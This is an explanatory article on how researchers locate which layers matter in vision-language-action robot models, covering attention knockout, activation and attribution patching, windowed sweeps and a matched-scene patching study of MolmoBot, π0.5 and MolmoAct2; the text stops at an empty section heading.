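# Where causal dependencies concentrate across layers in vision-language-action robot models

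## Robot models and the layers inside them

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already been trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. This model becomes the VLA's backbone. Many VLAs add a second, smaller network, the action expert, which uses the backbone's representations to generate continuous motion commands.

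Both parts are stacks of layers, 18 deep in one much-studied model and 36 in two others. Training, rather than the designers, determines which layers a behaviour depends on. The direct way to identify them is to interfere with a layer and measure what changes. Researchers use this method to learn whether a behaviour, such as reaching for the right object, depends on a few neighbouring layers or on many.

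### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

The models are all transformers, which process a sequence of tokens. Each token represents a small piece of the input, such as part of a word, a patch of an image, or a joint reading. For each token, the network keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model joins the image and text vectors end to end and passes the sequence through a series of blocks, called layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a feed-forward network (MLP) transforms each position separately. Tokens interact only through attention, so that is how the word "apple" affects other positions.

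Attention works by matching. From its current vector, each position computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ compares its query with the key at every position $j$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes in the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

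Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A mask determines which pairs of positions can interact. Language models normally use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes this mask as setting the score $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ wherever $j$ comes after $i$, which makes the weight zero. Experimenters can also set scores to $-\infty$ to block a chosen pathway.

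Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z'_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(z_\ell), \qquad z_{\ell+1} = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z'_\ell)$$

The running vector $z$ is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, so what layer 5 writes can still be there at layer 20, even if the layers in between don't use it. What it means to say that "layer 12 matters" therefore depends on the experiment. Deleting layer 12's contribution removes one term from a long sum. Replacing the stream just after layer 12 changes everything the network has written at that position so far. The two experiments can give very different results for the same layer without either being wrong.

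### From "pick up the apple" to a movement

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares three vision-language-action models (VLAs) layer by layer. One example in the paper has an apple on the left of a table, a banana on the right, and the instruction "pick up the apple".

The images first pass through a vision encoder, a separate network that turns image patches into vectors. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a family of vision-language models from the Allen Institute for AI that two of the robot models build on. A connector pools each two-by-two window of patches into one vector and projects it to the language model's input width. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, and the words of the instruction follow them as text tokens. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* estimates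 the whole context at 928 tokens for MolmoBot, one of the two robot models, and each backbone layer applies about 101 million parameters to these tokens.

MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot are both built on Molmo2, but they take in the robot's state at different places. MolmoAct2 rounds each state value to one of 256 levels and appends it to the prompt as a token, so the state passes through the backbone. MolmoBot sends the state directly to the action expert, so its backbone layers can carry information about the joint readings only to the extent that the arm is visible in the camera images.

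At some layer, the network has to combine which object the instruction names with where that object is. The attention mask determines the token positions where this can happen. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, places its image tokens before the text under a one-way mask, so the image tokens cannot attend to the instruction. In Molmo2, image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, but in the two robot models built on it they still cannot attend to the instruction that follows them. When MolmoBot is given the same scene with "apple" in one run and "banana" in another, the activations at the image positions are identical in every layer. These models therefore have to combine object and location at the text positions or later.

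π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, works otherwise. Its backbone is PaliGemma, and *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of how vision-language models segment images, describes PaliGemma's mask as two-way across all input tokens, image and text alike. In π0.5 an image patch can therefore take in the word "apple", and a layer's image tokens may hold information about the task as well as the scene.

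Vision-language-action models usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of commands predicted at once. *MolmoB0T* (2026), which introduces MolmoBot, reports chunks of 16 actions, of which the robot executes 8 before the model runs again on fresh images. MolmoAct2's chunks cover one second, or 10, 15 or 30 steps depending on the robot's control rate. A closed-loop rollout is a full attempt at a task, in which the robot acts, observes the result and acts again.

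### How the backbone connects to the actions

OpenVLA maps actions to entries in the language model's vocabulary, so the backbone generates them one after another, like words, without an action expert. Images, instruction and actions all pass through one stack of layers, and every action token can attend to the rest of the input at every layer.

The other models generate continuous commands with a separate module, and they train it by flow matching. During training, the developers take a demonstrated action chunk $a$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix the two:

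$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The expert receives the mixture, the time $t$ and the backbone's representations, and learns to predict the velocity $a - \epsilon$ that leads from noise to action. To act, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. If the noise value for one joint is −0.4 and the right command is 0.6, the ideal velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 cover the distance. MolmoBot takes ten steps per chunk. The backbone runs only once, and its representations stay fixed while the expert refines the movement. Different noise can give a different movement, so a fair comparison between two runs must use the same starting noise.

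The models differ most in what the backbone passes to the expert. In π0.5, the two share attention. At each layer, the action tokens attend jointly to one another and to the keys and values that the backbone computes at that layer. MolmoBot's expert has as many layers as its backbone, and each one uses cross-attention. The queries come from the expert, and the expert layer computes its own keys and values from the hidden states (the residual stream) of the matching backbone layer.

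*MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also pairs backbone and expert layers one to one. Each expert layer receives the keys and values that its matching backbone layer computed for its own attention, after a learned linear projection to the expert's width. The developers first train the backbone to predict discrete action tokens, a compressed code with 2,048 entries for one second of motion. They then add the expert and train it while blocking its error signal from reaching the backbone. They remove the block only when they fine-tune the model for a particular robot, so until then, whatever the backbone has learned about actions comes from predicting tokens.

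*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which has a different design. Its backbone encodes the images and instruction into a set of embeddings. An action module then draws on these embeddings through 32 layers that alternate between cross-attention and self-attention. By default, a mask lets the module attend to the instruction's tokens only at every fourth layer. If a test finds language effects at regular intervals in this module, the architecture explains at least part of that pattern.

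| Model | Backbone | Action module | Connection | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Llama-based language model | None | Backbone generates action tokens | Image tokens cannot read the instruction |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma, 18 layers | 18 layers | Shared attention at every layer | Image tokens can read the instruction |
| MolmoBot | Molmo2-4B, 36 layers | 36 layers | Cross-attention to each layer's hidden states | Image tokens cannot read the instruction |
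| MolmoAct2 | Molmo2-ER, 36 layers | 36 layers | Cross-attention to each layer's keys and values | Image tokens cannot read the instruction |
| GR00T N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 32 layers, alternating cross- and self-attention | Cross-attention to the backbone's embeddings | Action module reads instruction tokens at every fourth layer |

The connections and expert depths for MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 come from their developers' papers. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* gives MolmoBot's figure of 36, π0.5's figure of 18 and the masks of both Molmo-based models. The OpenVLA and GR00T N1.7 rows use descriptions by outside researchers who tested those models. The OpenVLA description is from Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, and the GR00T N1.7 description is from Wulff and Cangelosi.

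Layer numbers are not comparable across rows. Layer 16 is near the top of π0.5's backbone but below the middle of MolmoBot's, and in GR00T N1.7's action module it is part of a different kind of stack.

The connection also limits what a localisation result can mean. Some designs, including SmolVLA and the earlier GR00T N1, condition the action module on only some of the backbone's layers, in the extreme case on just one. Fang and colleagues object that using only the final hidden state "compresses the backbone into a single residual-stream representation". In a single-layer design, everything the images and the instruction contribute must pass through that layer's output, so an experimenter who replaces the output will find a large effect there and nowhere else along the connection, whatever the model has learned. MolmoBot's expert can read from 36 places, so if its behaviour turns out to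 depend on two or three of them, training produced that pattern. Even a single-layer connection doesn't determine how many earlier backbone layers are needed to produce the features that pass through it.

### LIBERO and the success rate

Many of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which researchers commonly train and test VLAs. The suites that recur are LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10, also known as LIBERO-Long. Tasks within the first three suites differ, respectively, in where objects are placed, which object the robot must handle and what it must achieve. LIBERO-10 has ten tasks with longer, multi-step instructions. The model typically gets two camera views, one of the table and one from the robot's wrist.

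The standard measure is the success rate, the share of closed-loop rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Shi and colleagues ran 200 rollouts per suite. With nothing disabled, π0.5 succeeded in 93.5% on LIBERO-10, 96.0% on Goal, 98.5% on Spatial and 99.5% on Object. OpenVLA succeeded in 58.0%, 74.5%, 75.5% and 74.0%. A rate of 58% over 200 rollouts has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so a small drop for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 may be noise. A drop of the same size for π0.5 on Object would be easier to distinguish from noise.

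Success rate is also a coarse measure because each rollout counts only as a success or a failure. A robot that drifts off course after an intervention on a layer may correct itself at the next observation and still finish, in which case the success rate does not reflect the intervention's effect. Other researchers therefore compare predicted movements directly, without running the robot. LIBERO's recorded demonstrations also allow this comparison. Wulff and Cangelosi, for example, drew 10,000 single time steps from 378 recorded LIBERO-10 episodes. The comparison detects small changes in the output, but it cannot show whether they would have made the robot fail the task.

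### Narrow or spread

A behaviour might depend on a narrow bottleneck, a small set of adjacent layers that accounts for most of the measured effect, or the dependence might be spread across many layers. Spread dependence can be serial or redundant. In serial dependence, many layers are each necessary, so disabling any one of them breaks the behaviour. In redundant dependence, other layers can make up for the loss of any single layer, so the behaviour fails only when the experimenter disables many together. A test that disables one layer at a time shows no effect under redundancy, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the behaviour does not use those layers.

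Where causal dependencies concentrate affects how engineers can diagnose a robot's failures. A robot that picks up the banana when the instruction names the apple may have misread the image or lost the word "apple", or the action expert may have failed to use a target that the backbone had computed correctly. Shi and colleagues found that VLAs attend to the relevant parts of the image but often fail to respond to fine changes in the instruction, a failure that success rates on familiar tasks can hide. An engineer can tell these causes apart by inspecting one region of the network if the dependence is narrow, but not if it is spread across many layers.

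Where causal dependence concentrates also matters for interventions. Someone who wants to monitor a robot's intended target, or change it by editing activations while the robot runs, has to choose a layer. One edit can be enough if the behaviour depends on a narrow bottleneck, but if it depends on several layers redundantly, the unedited layers may preserve the old behaviour, and the edit will seem to have failed for some other reason.

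On a robot, computation adds delay between seeing and moving. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports that MolmoBot uses 11.93 trillion arithmetic operations to produce one chunk: 7.25 trillion in the backbone (about three fifths of the total), 2.46 trillion in the vision encoder and 2.22 trillion in the action expert. Developers who trim such models have mostly chosen what to cut by rules of thumb, such as the similarity of representations in neighbouring layers, or by testing cuts on a benchmark. A causal map of the layers would give them a reason to expect a particular cut to be safe before they retrain the model.

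## How to test whether a layer matters

To test whether a layer matters, an experimenter changes something inside the network while it runs and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. The experimenter can block a path between tokens or overwrite activations, in one layer or in many. These choices affect the result so much that two careful studies of the same model can produce different maps of which layers matter.

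### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from reading other chosen tokens. The experimenter adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax, the step that turns them into weights:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V;M) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 where position $i$ can attend to position $j$, and $-\infty$ where the experimenter blocks it. A blocked position gets zero weight, and the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one. Suppose an action token gives weight 0.6 to the image, 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to other action tokens. Blocking the image removes its contribution, but it also multiplies the other two weights by 2.5, to 0.75 and 0.25.

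Shi and colleagues sort the tokens into image patches, instruction words, structural tokens such as the newline, and action tokens. They also separate the stage in which the backbone builds its representation of the images and instruction from the later stage in which the model generates actions from it. For each path, they first block every layer to test whether the path matters at all, then block one layer or a few neighbouring layers to locate the dependence. They measure the effect by the success rate over whole tasks.

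Blocking the image in every layer during action generation lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 95.9 percentage points across the four LIBERO suites. Blocking the instruction's words at the same stage lowered it by 1.3 points. This contrast is a useful control because it shows that not every block breaks the model.

A knockout tests whether a path is necessary, but the result holds only for the particular block used. When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5's image and language tokens from exchanging information inside the backbone, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also stopped the action tokens from reading the text, success rose to 71.5%. Missing information cannot explain the drop to zero, because adding the second block removed even more information and success largely recovered. More likely, the first block left the text tokens with abnormal vectors, which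 then caused errors in the action tokens.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The practice grew out of causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, recalls facts. Their method uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter stores every activation.
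2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model becomes much less likely to answer "Seattle".
3. In the patched run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the vector at one layer and one token with its stored clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. To compare such effects across examples, researchers usually divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

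$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$m$ is the quantity the experimenter measures. $R$ is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it restores the clean result. The vector at layer 15 has an $R$ of about 0.47. The normalized trajectory shift $E$ used in some robot studies applies the same idea to predicted paths.

The second input can be noise or, in a robot experiment, an equally valid scene or instruction, such as "banana" in place of "apple". The test is then whether the patch moves the arm toward the banana. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* distinguishes two directions of copying, denoising and noising. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether one site is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether damage at that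 site is enough to disrupt the behaviour.

In the denoising direction, a large effect shows that the site carries information later layers can use, though the model may also work without it. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing to BLIP, a vision-language model, and found that the later layers mattered for all tokens. Researchers have since used patching to check what knockouts seem to show.

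In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared swapping token vectors with knocking out connections. They paired images that called for different answers to the same question. In every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, they replaced the text tokens' vectors with those from the paired image, so that the text and image tokens supported opposite answers. When the task was to name an object, the model followed the image tokens in 100% of synthetic pairs and 97% of natural ones. For spatial relations, it followed the text tokens in 98% of synthetic pairs and 91% of natural ones. The model therefore normally gets an object's identity directly from the image tokens. But when they blocked this direct route, the model got the answer through the text tokens and maintained its performance, so a knockout alone would have suggested that the direct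 route didn't matter.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every site. With 36 layers and five groups of tokens, that is 180 patched runs per example. Attribution patching estimates all of them at once from gradients, which give the slope of the measured quantity with respect to each activation. Wulff and Cangelosi write the estimate for layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx \left(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} \mathcal{M}$$

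The experimenter runs the model on the clean input and on the corrupted input, storing the activations $a_\ell$ at each layer. One backward pass through the corrupted run then gives the gradient of the measure $\mathcal{M}$ at every layer. Multiplying the difference in activations by this gradient estimates how much $\mathcal{M}$ would change if the clean activations replaced the corrupted ones. Wulff and Cangelosi use the flow-matching loss as $\mathcal{M}$, which is the squared error in the predicted velocity. A patch that restores the right movement lowers this loss, so its effect is negative.

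The estimate assumes that $\mathcal{M}$ changes linearly between the two activations, so it can be wrong when, for example, $\mathcal{M} = a^2$. If the corrupted value of $a$ is 0 and the clean value is 1, the true change is 1, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. If the values are swapped, the true change is −1 and the estimate is −2. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore repeat the measurement with exact patching on the layers that the estimate picks out, and find that the estimate's reliability differs between robot models. Their check catches overestimates more easily than underestimates, because a layer that wrongly scores near zero may never be retested.

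### Why similarity is not causation

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) often appears next to these interventions, but it involves no intervention. It compares two sets of activations, for example from two layers, or from one layer before and after training. The experimenter feeds $N$ inputs to the model, puts one vector per input into the rows of a matrix $X$, does the same for the other set in $Y$, subtracts the average from every column, and computes

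$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if both sets arrange the inputs in the same pattern, up to rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Shi and colleagues caution that the value depends on the dataset and on how the experimenter averages over tokens, so they compare profiles across layers and do not interpret single values.

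Measuring how much a layer changes the activations doesn't show whether later layers use the change. They may ignore a large change, while a small one in a direction they are sensitive to can change the action completely. Probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a layer's activations, also can't show whether later layers use that property. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of robot models, found that internal representations distinguished prompts with 99.3% accuracy even though the robots' behaviour did not change with the prompt.

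Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tried to show the same gap with patching. In three vision-language models, the right answer was readable in some middle layer for 68% to 91% of wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about objects. Patching the residual stream in those layers corrected 0 of 50 errors in one model, 0 of 44 in another, and at most 1 of 50 at any single site in the third. This null result is weaker than it looks because Zhang copied activations only from examples with the opposite correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, that opposite answer is the wrong one the model had already given, so there was little reason to expect the patch to correct the error.

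### Three places to patch

"Patching layer 12" can mean at least three experiments. The simplest replaces the whole residual stream at some token positions, including everything that earlier layers have added there. In an ordinary language model, doing this at every position makes the rest of the computation identical to the clean run, so $R$ equals 1 at every layer. Whole-stream patching is therefore informative only when the experimenter patches only some positions.

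If the experimenter instead replaces one sublayer's output, such as one MLP's, the later layers still compute from a mostly corrupted stream. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. Even restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 percentage points, less than the 8.7 from restoring one whole-stream vector.

In many vision-language-action models, the experimenter can also patch the connection to the action expert. In MolmoBot, the experimenter can replace only the copy of layer 12's hidden states that the expert reads and leave the backbone's stream unchanged. The change cannot spread to backbone layer 13, so any effect comes from what the expert reads from layer 12. The same architecture complicates whole-stream patching. If the experimenter replaces every position of MolmoBot's backbone at layer 20, the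 expert still reads corrupted hidden states from the layers below, and $R$ can fall short of 1.

### Why experimenters use windows

Blocking the action tokens' attention to the image at a single layer may have no effect, even in a model that depends heavily on the image. If the block is at layer 9, the residual stream still carries image information from layer 8 past it, and the action tokens can attend to the image again at layer 10. To make this bypass harder, experimenters block attention at several adjacent layers at once and move this window through the network. Shi and colleagues use windows of three, five and seven layers centred on the layer they report.

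Meng and colleagues used ten-layer windows for MLP and attention outputs, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. Each window covered 21% of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used ten-layer windows on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, so each covered 36% of the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) also studied GPT-J but used five-layer windows by default, or 18% of the network.

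Bypass is a smaller problem when the experimenter replaces the whole residual stream, because nothing at the patched position gets past the replacement. This may be why Salazar and colleagues found no difference between single-layer and windowed patching in their vision-language models. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) intervenes on sublayer outputs instead. It sets the self-attention output to zero at a single layer of VILA-U, a vision-language model, but across a run of adjacent layers in two other models whose errors had no single localised origin.

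Windows make a narrow dependence look wider than it is. If only layer 9 matters, a three-layer window produces an effect when it is centred on layer 8, 9 or 10. Meng and colleagues' ten-layer window would spread the effect of one decisive layer over ten plotted positions. In general, a band of $u$ important layers shows up as $u + w - 1$ positions under a window of $w$ layers. Near the ends of the network, windows contain fewer layers, so their effects come out smaller.

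A fixed window size also distorts comparisons between models of different depths. Three layers are 17% of π0.5's 18-layer backbone but only 8% of MolmoBot's 36, so covering the same share of both takes six layers in MolmoBot for every three in π0.5. A seven-layer window covers 39% of π0.5's backbone, which is probably too much to count as narrow.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the effect of patching windows of three, five and ten MLP layers with the summed effects of patching the same layers one at a time. The windowed peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum. Some of the effect therefore appears only when several layers are patched together, and patching a window can turn a faint single-layer peak into a sharp one. Reporting single-layer results alongside windowed ones lets readers see when this has happened.

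Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict whether editing that layer will change the fact. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1 percentage points. Their edits changed weights, while most robot interventions change activations, so the result may not carry over. It is still a reason to test a proposed edit directly instead of choosing the layer from a trace.

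### A worked example with six connections

Imagine an action expert that reads the backbone through six connections. Patching all six moves the predicted movement the full distance from the apple to the banana, and the connections contribute additively, with shares of 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05. The same network gives four different profiles:

| Connection | Patched alone | Window of three centred here | Connection 1 up to here | All except this one |
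|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Patching connection 4 alone gives 0.55. The window over connections 3 to 5 gives 0.90, and the windows on either side give 0.68 and 0.85, so the windowed profile looks like a broad plateau even though connection 3 accounts for only 0.10. The cumulative sweep in the fourth column adds one connection at a time, and its largest jump, from 0.15 to 0.70, correctly points to connection 4. In the leave-out sweep in the last column, patching everything except connection 4 gives 0.45, so the other five together still account for nearly half of the movement.

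Whether this network has a narrow bottleneck depends on how much of the effect a researcher requires the bottleneck to carry. One connection accounts for 55% of the effect, two neighbouring connections for 80%, and three for 90%. A claim that the effect is concentrated is clear only if it includes both the number of layers and the share they carry.

### Redundant and serial dependence

The effects of layers in a real network need not be additive. For example, any one of six layers might be enough to produce a behaviour in one network, while another network might need all six.

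| Network | Disable one layer | Disable all six | Restore one in a corrupted run | Restore all except one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one layer suffices | No loss | Total loss | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| All six layers needed | Total loss | Total loss | No recovery | No recovery |

In a redundant network, any one of six layers is enough, while a serial network needs all six. Knocking out one layer at a time makes every layer look unimportant in the redundant network and decisive in the serial one. Restoring one layer at a time, with the other five still disabled, gives the opposite impression.

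Combining single-site and leave-out patching helps distinguish these cases. In the additive example, patching connection 4 alone scores 0.55 and patching everything else scores 0.45, for a total of 1. The total is 2 in the redundant network and 0 in the serial network. The redundant result assumes that the corrupted run merely lacks the information. If one patched layer carries "banana" while the other five carry "apple", the outcome depends on how the network resolves the conflict, and a single patch may do nothing.

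In their sweeps, Shi and colleagues treat a path as distributed if blocking every layer is destructive but blocking any single window has only a mild effect. If blocking a narrow window causes a large drop, they treat those layers as a candidate bottleneck. This rule detects redundancy but can mistake serial dependence for a bottleneck. Blocking any window in a serial network causes a large drop, so the number of separate destructive windows also matters.

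In Shi and colleagues' LIBERO-10 tests, blocking the image during generation cut π0.5's success to 4% at the most vulnerable position, which lay inside one critical region. Blocking the text cut OpenVLA's success to zero at several positions. Shi and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA distributes critical information more broadly. By the definitions above, however, failure from blocking any one of several positions indicates serial dependence and is not evidence that the layers hold spare copies of the information.

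### Cumulative sweeps in vision-language models

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, used cumulative sweeps to find layers where a model doesn't need to process image tokens. They replaced the outputs of the attention and MLP projections with average activations from 100 examples. This is gentler than setting the outputs to zero because it keeps a layer's typical contribution and removes only what is specific to the current image. One sweep began at the input and added later layers, and the other began at the output and added earlier ones. Replacing the outputs of many early and late layers had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell once the replacement reached the middle layers, roughly 14 to 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Replacing the text tokens' activations harmed performance across most of the network.

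Cumulative sweeps tend to make the middle layers look important because a sweep has already disabled every layer on one side by the time it reaches them. If a model has six interchangeable layers and needs any three of them, the forward sweep fails at layer 4 and the backward sweep at layer 3, so the centre looks sensitive even though no layer matters more than another. The sweeps would also make layers 1–3 and layers 4–6 each look safe to replace, although replacing all six would break the model.

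Chowdhury and colleagues take the union of the safe layers from their two sweeps. Each sweep was allowed to lose up to 3% of validation accuracy, and the combined model kept about 94% of its original accuracy on the test data. Part of the extra loss may come from the small validation sets of 100 examples, and part may come from combining two sets of layers that are safe only separately. Sweeping a fixed-size window through the network would test whether the middle layers are special.

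### From language models to robots

Researchers developed most of these tools for language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, written for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, warns that the tools rely on properties that robot models often lack. It lists seven, including a single residual stream, a single output matrix that turns vectors into words, layers that are all alike, one forward pass per output, and a target word that the experimenter can check. A VLA lacks two to six of these properties, depending on its design, and the tools then still produce plausible numbers, but those numbers no longer mean the same thing. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, likewise attributes part of the difficulty to the mix of input types and to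 designs that join a transformer to a diffusion module.

The most obvious change is in the output. Meng and colleagues could measure the probability of "Seattle", but a model that generates continuous commands has no equivalent word to measure. Wulff and Cangelosi measure the error relative to a recorded demonstration, which is sensitive to small changes but can miss large ones. If the demonstrated value is 0.6, predictions of 0.4 and 0.8 have the same squared error, so a patch that moves the prediction from 0.4 to 0.8 appears to have no effect. An error measure also penalises a different movement that would have completed the task equally well. Comparing the predicted paths with each other would catch the changes that the error measure misses, but wouldn't show whether a different movement still completes the task.

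A robot model with an action expert has at least two residual streams, and information can enter them at different points. MolmoBot's joint readings go straight to the expert, so a patch that replaces the entire backbone leaves them unchanged. Zhang could get a provisional answer from a language model's middle layer by applying the model's final output matrix to it. This method won't work on a backbone that feeds a separate flow-matching expert, because the backbone has no equivalent matrix for turning its vectors into movements.

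The layers in GR00T N1.7's action module also differ from one another. By default, only every fourth layer has access to the instruction, so a three-layer window contains at most one such layer, and a quarter of the possible windows contain none.

MolmoBot's expert generates a movement in ten flow-matching steps, so the experimenter has to decide whether to patch a layer at one step or at all ten. A patch at one step leaves nine steps in which the expert can undo the change, while a patch to the backbone's representations affects all ten. Comparing the two would therefore understate the expert's role. Patching the expert at every step creates a mismatch, because each step starts from the partly formed movement, which after the first patch no longer matches the run that supplied the activations.

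The disturbed and undisturbed runs must also start from the same noise. If two undisturbed runs with different noise end 2 centimetres apart, a 1-centimetre shift measured between runs with different noise could come from the noise alone. Repeating the comparison with several noise samples shows whether the effect holds for more than one.

A robot's output alters its next input, which is the hardest change to accommodate. If a patch changes how the arm moves, the next camera images differ from those in the clean run, and the stored activations no longer match the scene. Attention knockout needs no stored activations, so an experimenter can keep it in place for a whole task. Patching is easiest to interpret for a single prediction, where both runs start with the same arm position and the same noise. However, an experimenter can't tell from a single prediction whether errors too small to notice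 in one chunk add up over a task until the gripper misses the object.

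## Swapping activations between matched scenes

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports more than 775,000 patches on single predictions of π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. Each patch copies activations from a donor run into a recipient run. The runs differ only in which object the instruction names, where the objects stand, or both. The researchers measure whether the arm's predicted path moves toward the other object. They patch the connections to learn where the action expert gets the information that steers the arm, and the backbone to learn how that information forms.

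### The scenes

The researchers placed 13 pairs of household objects in front of a robot in the DROID configuration, a common research setup with a Franka arm, a wrist camera and an external camera viewing the table. They recorded each pair in two layouts, swapping the left and right objects, for a total of 26 scenes. Each scene has two instructions, one for each object, so every pair yields four inputs.

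Four inputs form six pairs, of which two differ only in the instruction, two only in the layout, and two in both. The researchers use all six and copy activations in both directions, which gives 52 ordered pairs for each kind of difference. They repeat every patch with eight samples of starting noise, so a typical average covers 416 patches. The donor and recipient always have the same noise and robot state.

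The 416 patches come from only 13 object pairs, so they are not all independent tests. Changing the noise sample or swapping donor and recipient reuses the same two objects in the same scenes, and how well a result generalises therefore depends mainly on the object pairs. To account for this, the researchers resample whole object pairs when they compute confidence intervals for the connection tests.

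All the patches apply to the first timestep of an episode, when both objects are visible and the arm is in the same position in every run. The runs therefore differ only in the scene and the instruction.

### Measuring how far the path moves

The models output commands for the arm. The researchers convert these into gripper positions with forward kinematics, the geometry that gives the position of a robot's hand from the angles of its joints. They stack the positions over the whole action chunk into one long vector. Call the recipient's undisturbed path $u$, its path after the patch $p$ and the reference path $r$. The normalized trajectory shift $E$ is then

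$$E = \frac{(p - u)\cdot(r - u)}{(r - u)\cdot(r - u)}$$

The reference path is the one the model predicts in the recipient's own scene when the instruction names the other object. $E$ is 0 if the patch does not move the predicted path toward the reference path and 1 if it moves it the full distance.

Take a single position for simplicity. The undisturbed gripper ends at (0, 0) and the reference gripper ends at (10, 0), which is 10 centimetres to the right. If the patched gripper ends at (4, 3), then

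$$E = \frac{4 \times 10 + 3 \times 0}{10^2} = 0.4$$

The 3 centimetres of forward movement do not affect the score, because they are at right angles to the line between the two paths. A patched gripper at (−2, 0) would score −0.2, and one that overshot to (12, 0) would score 1.2. For a whole chunk, the formula sums these products over all positions before dividing. The two paths begin at the same point and then separate, so the later positions have the most weight.

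An average $E$ of 0.5 could mean that every patched path ends halfway between the apple and the banana, where the gripper would close on nothing, or that half of the paths switch completely to the banana while the other half stay with the apple. $E$ measures how strongly a patch affects the prediction, but because of this ambiguity it can't be converted into the probability that the robot picks up the other object.

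### Separating layout, object and location

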